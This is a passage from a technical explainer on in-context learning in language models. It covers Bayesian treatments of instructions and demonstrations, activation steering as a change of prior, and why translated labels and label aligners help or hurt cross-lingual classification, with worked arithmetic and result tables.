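The theory of Xie and colleagues leaves out instructions, but real prompts usually contain one, such as "Classify ticket priority". The Bayesian account can include it as one more piece of evidence about the concept. If the instruction, the demonstrations and the query are independent given the concept, the odds of the right concept θ* over a rival θ are

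odds after the prompt = prior odds × p(instruction | θ*)/p(instruction | θ) × p(query | θ*)/p(query | θ) × (a similar ratio for each demonstration)

In the Marie Curie example, the odds for a list of nationalities started at 1 to 9. Suppose the heading "People and their nationalities" is 20 times as likely above such a list as above biographical prose. The heading alone raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 0.69, slightly higher than after two demonstrations without the heading.

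We could also treat the prior multiplied by the instruction's factor as a new prior. The posterior is the same either way, so we can call an instruction either evidence or a change of prior. Unlike an instruction stated once, though, demonstrations multiply the odds again each time one is added.

### Instructions that training never paired with the task

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) call an instruction "supported" for a task if the training distribution gives the pair a probability above zero, and "unsupported" otherwise. An unsupported instruction may still use common words. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while in a model's coding data it mostly means "undo".

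If training never paired "revert" with drafting replies, p(instruction | θ*) is zero. If some other concept allows the whole prompt, the correct concept θ* then has a posterior of exactly zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. If every concept makes the prompt impossible, the posterior is zero divided by zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define a prediction. Training doesn't determine one either, because it penalises only bad predictions on text that the training distribution can produce. A model could predict all such text perfectly and still output anything after an impossible prompt.

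Probabilities of exactly zero are an idealisation. Xie and colleagues exclude them in their fifth assumption, and real language models give every token some probability. Tong and colleagues suggest that their analysis also applies to the more realistic case where a pairing is too rare for the model to learn.

### Seven prompt formats

They sort prompts by whether the instruction is supported and by how it appears.

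| Format | How the instruction appears | Supported? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Once | Yes | "Classify ticket priority" |
| 2 | Once | No | "revert" used to mean "reply" |
| 3 | The same wording in every demonstration | Yes | The field "task: sentiment" in every record |
| 4 | The same wording in every demonstration | No | A company's private label, "operation: Atlas" |
| 5 | Different wording in each demonstration | Yes | "sentiment" in one, "tone" in another |
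| 6 | Different wording in each demonstration | No | Private labels from several companies |
| 7 | The same wording, with some corrupted copies | Mixed | "sentiment" with a few different typos |

For the supported formats (1, 3 and 5), they prove that once the number of demonstrations N is large enough,

|model's probability − right probability| ≤ β × exp(−α × N) + model error

Here α is half the average evidence, in nats, that each demonstration provides against the closest rival. The constant β covers everything that does not grow with N, such as the prior and a shared instruction. The model error is the gap between the network and the ideal Bayesian predictor.

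This bound applies to the probability of an answer, whereas the main theorem of Xie and colleagues guarantees only that the right label is the most probable one. But the stronger result depends on Tong and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrations are independent given the task. That assumption removes the problem Xie and colleagues set out to solve, which is the noise added by the joins between demonstrations.

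The size of α depends on which demonstrations the user picks. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they provide no evidence for one rule over the other. "Australia → Sydney" rules out "name the capital". In a test that asked for the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B was 20 per cent accurate with eight demonstrations that fitted several rules and 60 per cent accurate with eight that pointed to one rule.

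### Why one odd instruction costs less than many

Suppose that each demonstration is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, and that an odd instruction favours the rival by a factor of 1,000. Five demonstrations are enough to offset the instruction, because 4⁵ is 1,024, and each further demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept by four. The instruction increases β but does not change α.

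In this model, copying the odd instruction into every demonstration does not increase the penalty. The writer chose the wording once, so the copies count as a single observation.

If each demonstration has its own odd wording, the harm can grow with the number of demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration would normally multiply the odds of the correct task by 4, but every wording favours the same rival task by a factor of three. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds by only 4/3, so ten of them improve the odds about 18-fold instead of about a million-fold. If the wordings favour the rival by a factor of five, each demonstration multiplies the odds by 4/5, and adding more makes the prediction worse. Tong and colleagues prove that there is no general guarantee for this format, and that with only two tasks the posterior can move entirely to the wrong one.

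Occasional typos fall in between. If one demonstration in ten has a typo that favours the rival by a factor of five, the average evidence per demonstration drops only from 1.39 to 1.23 nats.

### How much rests on the assumed extension

These calculations give the odd instruction a finite factor, even though its probability with the right task is zero. To get this factor, Tong and colleagues represent instructions as embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses for tokens. They draw a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one and smoothly extend the logarithm of the likelihood ratio along it. A Transformer built from standard smooth operations provides this kind of extension.

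They acknowledge that the training distribution does not determine the values along this line. They describe a function that is zero at every supported instruction but can be arbitrarily large at the unsupported one. Adding it to a model's scores would change none of its predictions after supported instructions, but could completely change its answer after the unsupported one. The extension also departs from Bayes' rule for a word like "revert", which other tasks do use. Bayes' rule makes the right task impossible, while the extension gives it only a finite penalty.

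The exponential decline does not depend on the details of the extension. As they point out, any fixed, finite penalty would give the same rate. The theorem about a shared odd instruction holds because evidence that grows in proportion to N eventually exceeds a constant. The theorem is correct, but it does not establish whether a real network treats an odd instruction as a fixed penalty. If it doesn't, the discrepancy becomes part of the model error, which need not shrink as N grows.

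### What the experiments found

The researchers measured the model error by training five small Transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication of remainders, where they could calculate the reference prediction. They then moved the instruction away from a familiar one, measuring the distance in units of the typical separation between familiar instructions. At a distance of 0.25, the largest gap in any answer's probability averaged 0.125 with one demonstration and 0.099 with 64. At a distance of 4, it averaged 0.525 with one and 0.562 with 64. Even 64 demonstrations did not remove the error, and the bound allows almost any answer when the instruction is very unfamiliar.

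Even without odd instructions, small Transformers were much less accurate than exact Bayesian inference. With eight demonstrations that clearly separated the three operations, the trained Transformers had an average error about the task of 6.3 per cent, while the exact Bayesian error was below one in a trillion.

Another experiment tested whether networks treat copies of an instruction as one observation. As predicted, the effect of the instructions grew with the number of distinct wordings and not detectably with the number of copies. But each distinct wording added only about 0.0003 nats, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor would have shifted by about 2.6 nats, given the probabilities in the training data.

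The test on a large model, Qwen3-235B, used three-digit addition. The demonstrations always showed correct sums, but in some prompts the symbol was "×" throughout, and in others it varied at random among "×", "/" and "−". Tong and colleagues tracked how much the log probability of each correct digit changed as they increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 50. With a constant "×", the model's predictions were unstable at first and then settled, but with varying symbols they kept fluctuating even in long prompts.

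This fits the theory qualitatively, but the test used a single query, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. Nobody knows whether Qwen's training data ever paired these symbols with sums. The varying symbols also favour different rival hypotheses, so the penalties they impose need not add up against any one hypothesis.

The researchers also consider tasks missing from the training distribution. No prompt can give such a task a positive posterior, but a model may still manage it as a sequence of familiar steps, although the errors from each step add up. Llama 3.2 3B added seven-digit numbers more steadily when its plan used operations it had practised. A plan that included unpractised seven-digit additions did worse than answering directly. A model could do cross-lingual classification the same way, by choosing an English label and then translating it, but the usual set-up reads the label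 probabilities before the model can write the English label.

### How many demonstrations is a description worth?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure an instruction's value by the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error equally. They treat a description of the task as a prior with two properties. Specificity is how little the description leaves open, and reliability is the probability p that it is about the right task:

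prior = p × (prior given by the description) + (1 − p) × (prior without it)

They first study linear regression, where a task is a set of weights and a description indicates particular values for them. With five weights and a description that places each within about 0.1 of its true value, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations if it is fully reliable, but only 4.7 if there is a 10 per cent chance that it is irrelevant.

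The drop is so large because, without demonstrations, nothing indicates whether the description is relevant. The best predictor can only hedge, multiplying the described weights by 0.9. Its expected squared error is then

error = [(1 − p²) × v₀ + p² × v] × d

where d is the number of weights, v₀ is the variance of each without a description, and v is the variance that a relevant description leaves. With v₀ = 10 and v = 0.01, the error is 0.05 for the reliable description and about 9.5 for the unreliable one. Making the unreliable description more specific hardly helps, because the 9.5 comes almost entirely from the first term.

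Demonstrations lift this limit by showing whether the description fits. After 100 demonstrations, the unreliable description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. The value of a reliable description that covers only three of the five weights also rises, from 3.2 demonstrations to 44, because most of the error at first comes from the weights it leaves out.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested six language models on a simpler problem, estimating the mean of a source of noisy numbers. The prompt could include a sentence describing the bell curve the mean came from, for example one centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30. Under Bayesian inference, the most specific descriptions were worth 34.6 demonstrations. All five models tested without written reasoning got less than a third of this value. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B matched it.

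These three models also used the stated precision. When the researchers called the descriptions less precise without changing their accuracy, the Bayesian value fell to 13.7 and the models' values fell to between 11 and 14. When the prompt gave the description a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the Bayesian value was 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached this value with reasoning but only about 1 without it.

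Ordinary instructions rarely state their precision or reliability as numbers, so the results may not carry over to them. But Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with coins, where sample flips influenced small models much more than a stated bias did. The results without reasoning are the relevant ones for classification from next-token probabilities, and they suggest that models underuse the information in an instruction.

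### What prompts cannot do

Even an ideal Bayesian predictor has limits that no prompt can overcome. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that a long enough text prompt can make such a predictor nearly optimal for any single task with a positive prior probability. A prompt may fail if the target is a mixture of several tasks or a task that needs behaviour unlike anything in training.

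They trained small Transformers and LSTMs on coins whose biases were all equally likely, then tried every sequence of six flips as a prefix for a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. None was optimal. The formula for such coins gives a forecast of 2/8, or 0.25, after one head in six flips, and 1/8, or 0.125, after no heads. The posterior is also still spread out after six flips, so each new flip changes the forecast.

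A soft prefix did reach the optimum. A soft prefix is a short sequence of vectors that training adjusts while the network's weights stay fixed. The vectors go where token embeddings normally would, but they need not match any token, so no user could type them. Six such vectors gave the network more information about the coin than any six flips could.

Soft prefixes failed when the target was a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If all biases start out equally likely, the posterior after any sequence of flips has a single peak, so it cannot be split evenly between two separate values. Extending the prefix to 25 vectors did not help, but adjusting the network's weights did.

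Strictly, the Bayesian theory does not cover soft prefixes, because its concepts assign probabilities only to text. Genewein and colleagues tuned a soft prefix that made an untrained Transformer predict flips of coins with unknown bias almost optimally, although its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than those used in tuning. That network had no learned concepts to choose among, so a successful soft prefix is not evidence of inference over concepts. The same caution applies to the trained "concept" tokens that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used to select demonstrations.

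### Steering as a change of prior

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity as it reads the prompt. One way to find the vector is to average the activity over prompts that express a concept and subtract the average over contrasting prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the prior of a concept, while demonstrations add evidence for it. For a target concept against its opposite,

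log odds = a × m + b + g × N^(1 − h)

Here m is the strength of steering, a is its effect per unit, and b is the log prior odds without steering. N is the number of demonstrations, g is the strength of their evidence, and h is a discount that makes later demonstrations count for less. The model's probability of an answer that fits the concept is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)), which gives an S-shaped curve.

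The target concept takes the lead when the log odds reach zero. If they start below zero, this happens at

N = (−(a × m + b)/g)^(1/(1 − h))

With invented values of b = −6, g = 1.5 and h = 0.5, the model's behaviour changes at 16 demonstrations without steering, and at 4 with steering that adds 3 to the log odds. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change the number of demonstrations needed.

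The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. After up to 128 demonstrations of answers that matched the persona, the model answered yes or no to whether it would make a given statement. The researchers fitted a, b, g and h at some steering strengths and predicted the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. For the number of demonstrations at which the change occurred, the correlation was 0.97. Sentiment classification with permuted labels gave similar results.

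The fit is good evidence that the two effects add in log odds over the range tested, but weaker evidence that steering changes a prior. Anything that shifts the log odds by a constant, including a single instruction, would fit equally well. Under Bayes' rule, evidence from independent demonstrations should also grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues add the discount h to the rule because earlier studies found slower growth in real models.

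The formula fails when steering is too strong. Steering typically works in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also covers only two opposing concepts and fits average behaviour better than individual answers.

### What this implies for a label aligner

A label aligner such as "In Spanish bad means malo and good means bueno" is also an instruction. None of these four studies tested one, so applying their results to label aligners is an extrapolation.

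Sentences like this are common in language lessons but presumably rare next to labelled film reviews. In cross-lingual sentiment classification, the aligner may therefore be an unsupported instruction, or close to one, and may make a rival task, such as a vocabulary exercise, more likely. If so, its effect is fixed in size, so more demonstrations should help the model identify the task, and a few clear ones should outweigh the aligner.

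But the same demonstrations may also strengthen the evidence that answers come in English. Suppose the odds of Spanish to English answers start out even, the aligner multiplies them by 1,000, and each English label halves them. Ten demonstrations roughly cancel the aligner, and 20 leave odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of English. Repeating the aligner would not help if the model counts the copies as one observation. Steering the model towards Spanish would only delay the switch to English, since it also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

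The halving is the doubtful part of this argument. "Answer in the language of the input" and "always answer in English" both predict English labels for English reviews, so the demonstrations might not help an exact Bayesian tell which rule applies. The aligner's advantage would then persist no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Real models may behave differently, as Liu's did when they put most of their probability on words that had already appeared as labels.

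In the theory of Tong and colleagues, the answer depends only on the concept and the query, so an aligner can help select a concept but cannot supply the meaning of a word the model hasn't learned. When the model doesn't already associate "malo" with bad reviews, the aligner can help only if one of the model's concepts is a general rule for using translations given in the text. This limit matters most for low-resource languages, where the model is least likely to have learned the label words.

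If English demonstrations have both effects, adding more of them should lower the total probability of the two Spanish labels while raising the correct label's share of that total. The usual scoring compares only those two labels, so accuracy could improve even as the distribution over all possible answers moved further from the one the user wanted.

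## What has to be true for translated labels to work?

Someone who classifies a Spanish review by comparing "malo" with "bueno" expects the same result that "bad" and "good" would have given. Cahyawijaya and colleagues write that a label aligner is supposed to align the two distributions, but they call this "merely an idealistic assumption". They do not write the assumption as an equation, so the version below is a reconstruction based on the label sets that they and Tanwar and colleagues define.

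### The label-matching assumption

Start with a set of source labels, such as "bad" and "good". A translation τ gives each source label c a target label τ(c), so τ(bad) is "malo" and τ(good) is "bueno". The translation is one-to-one, meaning that no two source labels share a target label. Let D be the demonstrations, x the query in the target language and A the aligner, if there is one. As usual, we rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1 within each language:

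source(c) = p(c | D, x) / Σ p(c′ | D, x)

target(c) = p(τ(c) | D, A, x) / Σ p(τ(c′) | D, A, x)

The assumption then has two versions:

- Strong: target(c) = source(c) for every label and every query.
- Weak: for every query, the label with the highest target(c) also has the highest source(c).

If the model gives "bad" 0.9 and "good" 0.1, but "malo" 0.6 and "bueno" 0.4, the weak version holds and the strong one fails. The weak version is enough for someone who only wants the label, but not for someone who sends every prediction below 0.8 to a human reviewer.

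Both versions require the model's English and Spanish labels to agree, not to be accurate. A model that misreads a negative review still satisfies them if it prefers "good" among the English labels and "bueno" among the Spanish ones. The definition uses the same Spanish query on both sides of the comparison. If we used the query's English translation on one side, the assumption would also require the model to understand both texts equally well.

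A one-to-one translation of the labels does not always identify which language the model should use. In the label sets of Cahyawijaya and colleagues, "positivo" is the positive label in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Six languages of Indonesia, including Javanese and Batak, share the Indonesian labels "negatif", "netral" and "positif". The Nigerian Pidgin labels are identical to the English ones, so without an aligner the strong version is true by definition. Six of the ten languages of the Americas have no translated labels.

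### Splitting a label into meaning and wording

A model can favour the wrong label even when it has understood the review. To see how, split the probability of a label into two factors:

p("malo" | prompt) = p(bad | prompt) × p("malo" | bad, prompt)

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the review being bad. The second is the probability that it labels a bad review "malo" rather than "mala", "negativo" or the English "bad". The equation assumes that the model writes "malo" only to label a review as bad. If the word has other uses, the equation must add their probabilities. This sum has the same form as the posterior predictive, with meanings in place of concepts, and likewise does not require the network to store meanings separately from words.

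Ponti, Kreutzer and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Latent Translations for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, use a similar split for the input. The standard method translates a sentence into English and classifies the single most probable translation. They treat the translation as a hidden variable and average the classifier's predictions over several candidates:

p(label | sentence) = Σ p(label | translation) × p(translation | sentence)

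Their method, which can also tune the translator on the task, improved accuracy by up to 2.7 percentage points on average. They argue that a sentence may have several correct translations, each keeping a different part of its meaning, and that the most probable one may not represent the rest. Labels can also have several correct translations, so choosing "malo" as the only translation of "bad" discards any probability the model gives to the other Spanish words for it.

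### When the wrong label wins

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to a review being bad and 0.3 to it being good. It would express "bad" as "malo" with probability 0.05, and "good" as "bueno" with probability 0.20.

| | Belief | Chance of this wording | Score | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "malo" | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.37 |
| "bueno" | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.63 |

The model answers "bueno" although it thinks the review is probably bad. In general, "malo" wins only if

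p(bad) × p("malo" | bad) > p(good) × p("bueno" | good)

Dividing both sides by p(good) × p("malo" | bad) gives

p(bad) / p(good) > p("bueno" | good) / p("malo" | bad)

The left side is the odds on the meaning, here 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The right side is the wording ratio, here 0.20/0.05, or 4. The answer flips once the wording ratio exceeds the odds. With a ratio of 4, the model answers "malo" only if it gives more than 80 per cent probability to the review being bad. Very clear reviews still get the right label, and the errors caused by the ratio are all bad reviews labelled as good.

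English labels have a wording ratio too. If the belief is the same for both sets of labels, the strong version requires the two ratios to be equal, but they don't have to equal 1. For example, if "good" is also four times as easy to write as "bad", the two sets of labels match perfectly, even though both give the wrong answer for this review.

Tanwar and colleagues provide a test of the weak version without an aligner. They gave XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion weights, prompts for classifying Amazon reviews, and scored them with the target labels and again with the source labels. If the weak version held for every query, the two scores would be identical. For Spanish reviews, the macro-F1 averaged over five source languages was 0.731 with Spanish labels and 0.493 with source labels. For Mandarin reviews, it was 0.462 with Mandarin labels and 0.594 with source labels. The weak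 version therefore fails on many queries in both languages. Since the prompts were the same, the beliefs were too, so the difference must come from the wording of the labels. Translated labels are not always a handicap, since source labels did better only for German and Mandarin and worse for the other four languages.

Some of the German scores suggest a very large wording ratio. With Japanese or Mandarin demonstrations, macro-F1 on German reviews was 0.333. When two classes are equally common, a model gets this score by giving every review the same label, because one class then has an F1 of 0.667 and the other has zero. Random guessing would score about 0.5, although Tanwar and colleagues describe the German results as near-random. A heavily one-sided belief would also produce a score of 0.333, so the score alone cannot prove that the wording is the cause.

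### Why some labels are easier to write

GPT-3 can be strongly biased towards common words. Zhao and colleagues found that it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, a test with 14 equally common topics. How often GPT-3 predicted a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label's name is on the web. Translation changes these frequencies, and there is no reason for it to change them all by the same factor.

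The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long labels tend to score lower. The English label "politics" is "ndoro ndoro ochichi" in Igbo and "zvematongerwo enyika" in Shona, while "health" is a single word in both. The scoring formula of Cahyawijaya and colleagues doesn't adjust for length. Averaging per token, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, can overcorrect. For example, a two-token label with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25, and a six-token label with 0.7 per token has a total probability of 0.12. Averaging ranks the six-token label higher, even though the model is about half as likely to write it.

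A translated label can have several senses. Spanish speakers also use "bueno" to open a sentence, much as English speakers use "well", so some of the probability a model assigns to it is unrelated to the review. "Vinculación", the Spanish label for "entailment" in one of the datasets, ordinarily means a link or connection, so a model that correctly identifies an entailment might still not output that label.

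**Competing synonyms.** *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named for the way different strings with the same meaning divide a limited amount of probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". Its knowledge of geography is the same in both cases. In Spanish, grammatical gender adds more competing forms. Tanwar and colleagues give "positiva" as the right answer in their introductory example, while Cahyawijaya and colleagues use "positivo".

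Holtzman and colleagues tried to remove this competition on COPA, a test in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect. They reversed each question so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each possible answer. Rewording a correct answer from "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" changed the scored probability by a factor of about 55 in the original format and hardly at all in the reversed one. They conclude that competition is the main reason plain probabilities do badly. But reversal improved plain scoring for only four of eight model sizes, and for the largest GPT-3 it lowered accuracy from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. They expected some differences because the reversed questions read less naturally, but this also makes it hard to tell how much of the problem was due to synonyms.

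Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, work out when synonyms cannot matter. They define the amount of competition as the probability of all strings that share a meaning with some label, minus the probability of the labels themselves. This can never be more than the probability left over for strings that are not labels. Even if all of the leftover went to the runner-up, the answer would stay the same as long as

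1 − (total probability of the labels) < p(top label) − p(second label)

With labels at 0.55 and 0.35, the lead of 0.20 is larger than the leftover of 0.10, so the answer is guaranteed. In the Spanish example, the lead is 0.025 and the leftover is 0.905, so the answer is not guaranteed.

In a single-language prompt, demonstrations help to meet this condition by showing the model which words to use. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models two demonstrations and listed the answer choices in the prompt, competition could have changed at most 5 per cent of the predictions. In a cross-lingual prompt where the labels have to change language, however, the demonstrations show the wrong words, so repeating one is never correct. Zhao and colleagues found that a small GPT-3 model, given four examples of a fact-completion task, repeated one of the four answers 50.2 per cent of the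 time, although repeating was correct only 24.7 per cent of the time.

But putting more probability on the labels does not necessarily make the answers more accurate. Listing the choices made them much more probable but lowered accuracy for some models without instruction tuning, such as OPT 30B. Meeting Wiegreffe and colleagues' condition rules out one source of error, but the model can still infer the wrong meaning.

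### What calibration can repair

Calibration is the name that Zhao and colleagues give to their correction with the contentless query "N/A". In the Spanish example, suppose the model has no opinion about "N/A" and believes each meaning with probability 0.5. "Malo" then scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and "bueno" 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Dividing the original scores by these gives

"malo": 0.035/0.025 = 1.4

"bueno": 0.060/0.10 = 0.6

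These rescale to 0.7 and 0.3, which are exactly the model's beliefs. The wording chances have cancelled out.

The method works well when the distortion is the same for every query, and Zhao and colleagues found that it often is. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" too much probability, but moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 made it 94 per cent accurate. Without demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent. With four demonstrations, its accuracy on film reviews rose only from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent, since there was little left to correct.

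| Cause | Effect on the scores | Can calibration repair it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequency | Multiplies a label's score by about the same factor for every query | Yes |
| Several tokens | Much the same | Mostly |
| Several senses | Adds probability unrelated to the query | The top label in two-class tasks, but not the exact probabilities |
| Competing synonyms | Multiplies the score by a factor that may depend on the query | Only the part that stays constant |
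| Unbalanced labels in the demonstrations | Shifts all queries towards one label | Yes, if the shift is constant |
| A label word the model does not know | Makes the score independent of the belief | No |
| A query the model misunderstands | Changes the belief itself | No |

If the extra sense of "bueno" adds 0.03 to its score both after the review and after "N/A", the calibrated result for "malo" is 0.67, compared with a belief of 0.70. Synonyms can cause larger errors. If this particular review makes "decepcionante" (disappointing) more natural, the chance of "malo" might fall from 0.05 to 0.02. The calibrated scores are then 0.56 for "malo" and 0.60 for "bueno", so the answer is wrong again.

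Unknown label words are the most serious problem for low-resource languages. If the model is equally likely to write a label whichever class it infers, the label's score contains no information to recover. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect a similar problem in African languages. When they used Igbo labels throughout the prompt instead of English ones, XGLM's F1 score on news topics, weighted by class size, fell from 64.3 to 27.9. For Nigerian Pidgin, which uses the same label words as English, the score hardly changed (88.3 and 88.6). For Javanese sentiment, with Indonesian labels, it fell only from 62.8 to 59.6. These results fit their explanation, but the Igbo labels also include longer phrases, so their length may explain part of the drop.

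Calibration can also introduce errors. If the model assigns "good" a probability of 0.75 and "bad" 0.25 after "N/A", dividing by these probabilities triples the odds of "bad", so a review with a 70 per cent probability of "good" is labelled "bad". In Bayesian terms, the model's initial preference for "good" may be a reasonable estimate of how common each class is. Accuracy also depends on the contentless string. In a one-demonstration test on film reviews, it ranged from 69.1 per cent with "the" to 79.4 per cent with "the man.", compared with 66.5 per cent without calibration. For a cross-lingual prompt, "N/A" may be a poor choice because it does not indicate that the query is Spanish, and the model's word probabilities may differ after Spanish text. A contentless Spanish phrase would presumably be better.

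Holtzman and colleagues use a related correction, dividing by the label's probability after a short string typical of the task, such as "the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent, but lowered it on the easy part of ARC, another science test, from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. They think that many right answers in ARC are stock phrases, so their high prior probability was useful. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that nobody has shown when this correction gives the same answer as adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms. In their experiments, it generally lowered accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the answer choices.

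### What a change of language does to the theory

The wording problem would exist even if the model had identified the task with certainty. Changing the language also makes the task harder to identify, because several assumptions in the theory of Xie and colleagues then hold less well.

The first difficulty is the jump from a label to the next input, which is already improbable in an ordinary few-shot prompt. Tanwar and colleagues correctly argue that a switch to Spanish makes it even more improbable. But Bayes' rule compares concepts, so if the switch is equally improbable under all of them, it cancels out. It does harm when it is more probable under a rival concept, such as a language lesson, than under the right one.

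Even then, the switch happens only once, so enough demonstrations can outweigh it, just as they can outweigh a single odd instruction. If the switch favours a rival by a factor of a million, or 13.8 nats, five of the ten-token demonstrations from the earlier example of demonstration length would be enough, because each had a surplus of 3.3 nats. With seven-token demonstrations and a surplus of 0.3 nats each, it would take more than 40. Typical cross-lingual prompts contain far fewer than 40 demonstrations. Tanwar and colleagues used four, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues used three.

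The third assumption, on how inputs begin, is harder to satisfy. It limits how far the starting states in the prompt may differ from those that the right concept θ* produces after a delimiter, and that limit never exceeds 0.25. If each hidden state belongs to one language, a Spanish query meets the condition only if θ* starts Spanish text after a delimiter more than 75 per cent of the time. The English demonstrations meet it only if θ* starts English text that often, so the query and the demonstrations cannot both meet it.

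The proof uses this assumption only for the query, so a concept that nearly always continued in Spanish could still satisfy it, but the English demonstrations would then be unlikely under that concept. If the condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees the right label, but the model may still produce it. Once the model has processed the query, it no longer has to predict which language comes next.

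The fourth assumption requires the task to be among the concepts learned in pretraining. Whether a mixed-language task can be among them depends on how the theory represents language. If language is part of the concept, each document has only one language. A prompt that starts in English and ends in Spanish then has probability zero under every concept, so Bayes' rule gives no prediction. This also violates the fifth assumption. If language is part of the hidden state, a document can change language midway, and the prompt is improbable but possible. Treating language as part of the hidden state is more realistic, since web pages sometimes mix languages.

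Xie and colleagues suggest that models can build new concepts from familiar parts. If so, language could be one of those parts, and a model that has learned sentiment from English reviews and Spanish from other text might combine the two. This would explain how cross-lingual prompting can work, but the theorems do not cover such combinations.

The right concept also has to use the translated labels. In the theory, the correct answer is whatever token θ* makes most probable after the query. If the model's concept of a Spanish review site labels bad reviews "negativo", then "negativo" is the correct answer, and the theory doesn't guarantee anything about which of "malo" and "bueno" is more probable. If the concept does use "malo" and "bueno", and the English labels are also right, the first theorem would imply the weak version of the label-matching assumption in the limit of many demonstrations.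 It would not imply the strong version, because it guarantees only which label is most probable.

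## Does telling the model how the labels translate help?

Adding a label aligner to the prompt improved the multilingual model XGLM's answers in one study, but in another its answers were usually worse with the aligner. Tanwar and colleagues, who introduced the aligner, tested it on languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish and Japanese. Cahyawijaya and colleagues then tested it on a wider range, including many low-resource languages, and concluded that it does not work. Neither study explains the disagreement, but their detailed scores rule out some explanations and suggest others.

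### An aligner for 44 language pairs

Tanwar and colleagues gave XGLM four demonstrations in the source language, then the aligner, then a query in the target language. They wrote the aligners by hand in the source language, for example "In Española bad means malo and good means bueno". The fixed words around the query were in the target language, so a Spanish review followed "Revisar:" and the model continued after "Clasificación:". The baseline prompt omitted only the aligner. For both prompts, the researchers compared only the target labels, here "malo" and "bueno".

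They used three datasets, each with two classes. The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus (MARC) has product reviews in six languages (30 ordered pairs), CLS has reviews of books, DVDs and music in four languages (12 pairs), and HatEval has English and Spanish tweets labeled hateful or not hateful (2 pairs). They also tried replacing the random demonstrations with the source reviews most similar to the query, as measured by a separate multilingual model. The table gives macro-F1 on MARC, averaged over the five source languages.

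| Target language | Random demonstrations | Random, with aligner | Similar demonstrations | Similar, with aligner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.731 | 0.830 | 0.757 | 0.865 |
| French | 0.557 | 0.758 | 0.681 | 0.822 |
| Japanese | 0.499 | 0.730 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| English | 0.633 | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.795 |
| Mandarin | 0.462 | 0.335 | 0.557 | 0.337 |
| German | 0.345 | 0.338 | 0.375 | 0.350 |

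The gains on CLS were similar for French (0.495 to 0.711) and Japanese (0.631 to 0.776), but the German score fell from 0.524 to 0.490. On HatEval, the aligner helped with Spanish tweets (0.435 to 0.499) but not with English ones, where the score stayed at about 0.27.

With random demonstrations, the aligner raised the score for 29 of the 44 pairs, lowered it for 13 and left two unchanged. Eleven of the 13 losses were for German or Mandarin targets. The average therefore combines large, fairly reliable gains for most target languages with no gain or a sharp drop for these two.

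### Changing the wording of the aligner

Tanwar and colleagues replaced the aligner with other sentences to find out which part of it mattered. One named only the target language ("The following post is in Española"). Another translated the labels into a third language, such as French when the query was Spanish. A third used the target language but swapped the translations, so that "bad" meant "bien" and "good" meant "mal". They also tried omitting the aligner and comparing the source labels instead of the target ones. The scores are again macro-F1 on MARC.

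| Sentence added | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Mandarin | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.633 | 0.731 | 0.557 | 0.499 | 0.462 | 0.345 |
| Language name only | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.575 | 0.543 | 0.508 | 0.346 |
| Aligner for a third language | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.673 | 0.601 | 0.423 | 0.345 |
| Wrong aligner | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.647 | 0.544 | 0.339 | 0.338 |
| Right aligner | 0.722 | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.335 | 0.338 |
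| None, source labels compared | 0.570 | 0.493 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.594 | 0.441 |

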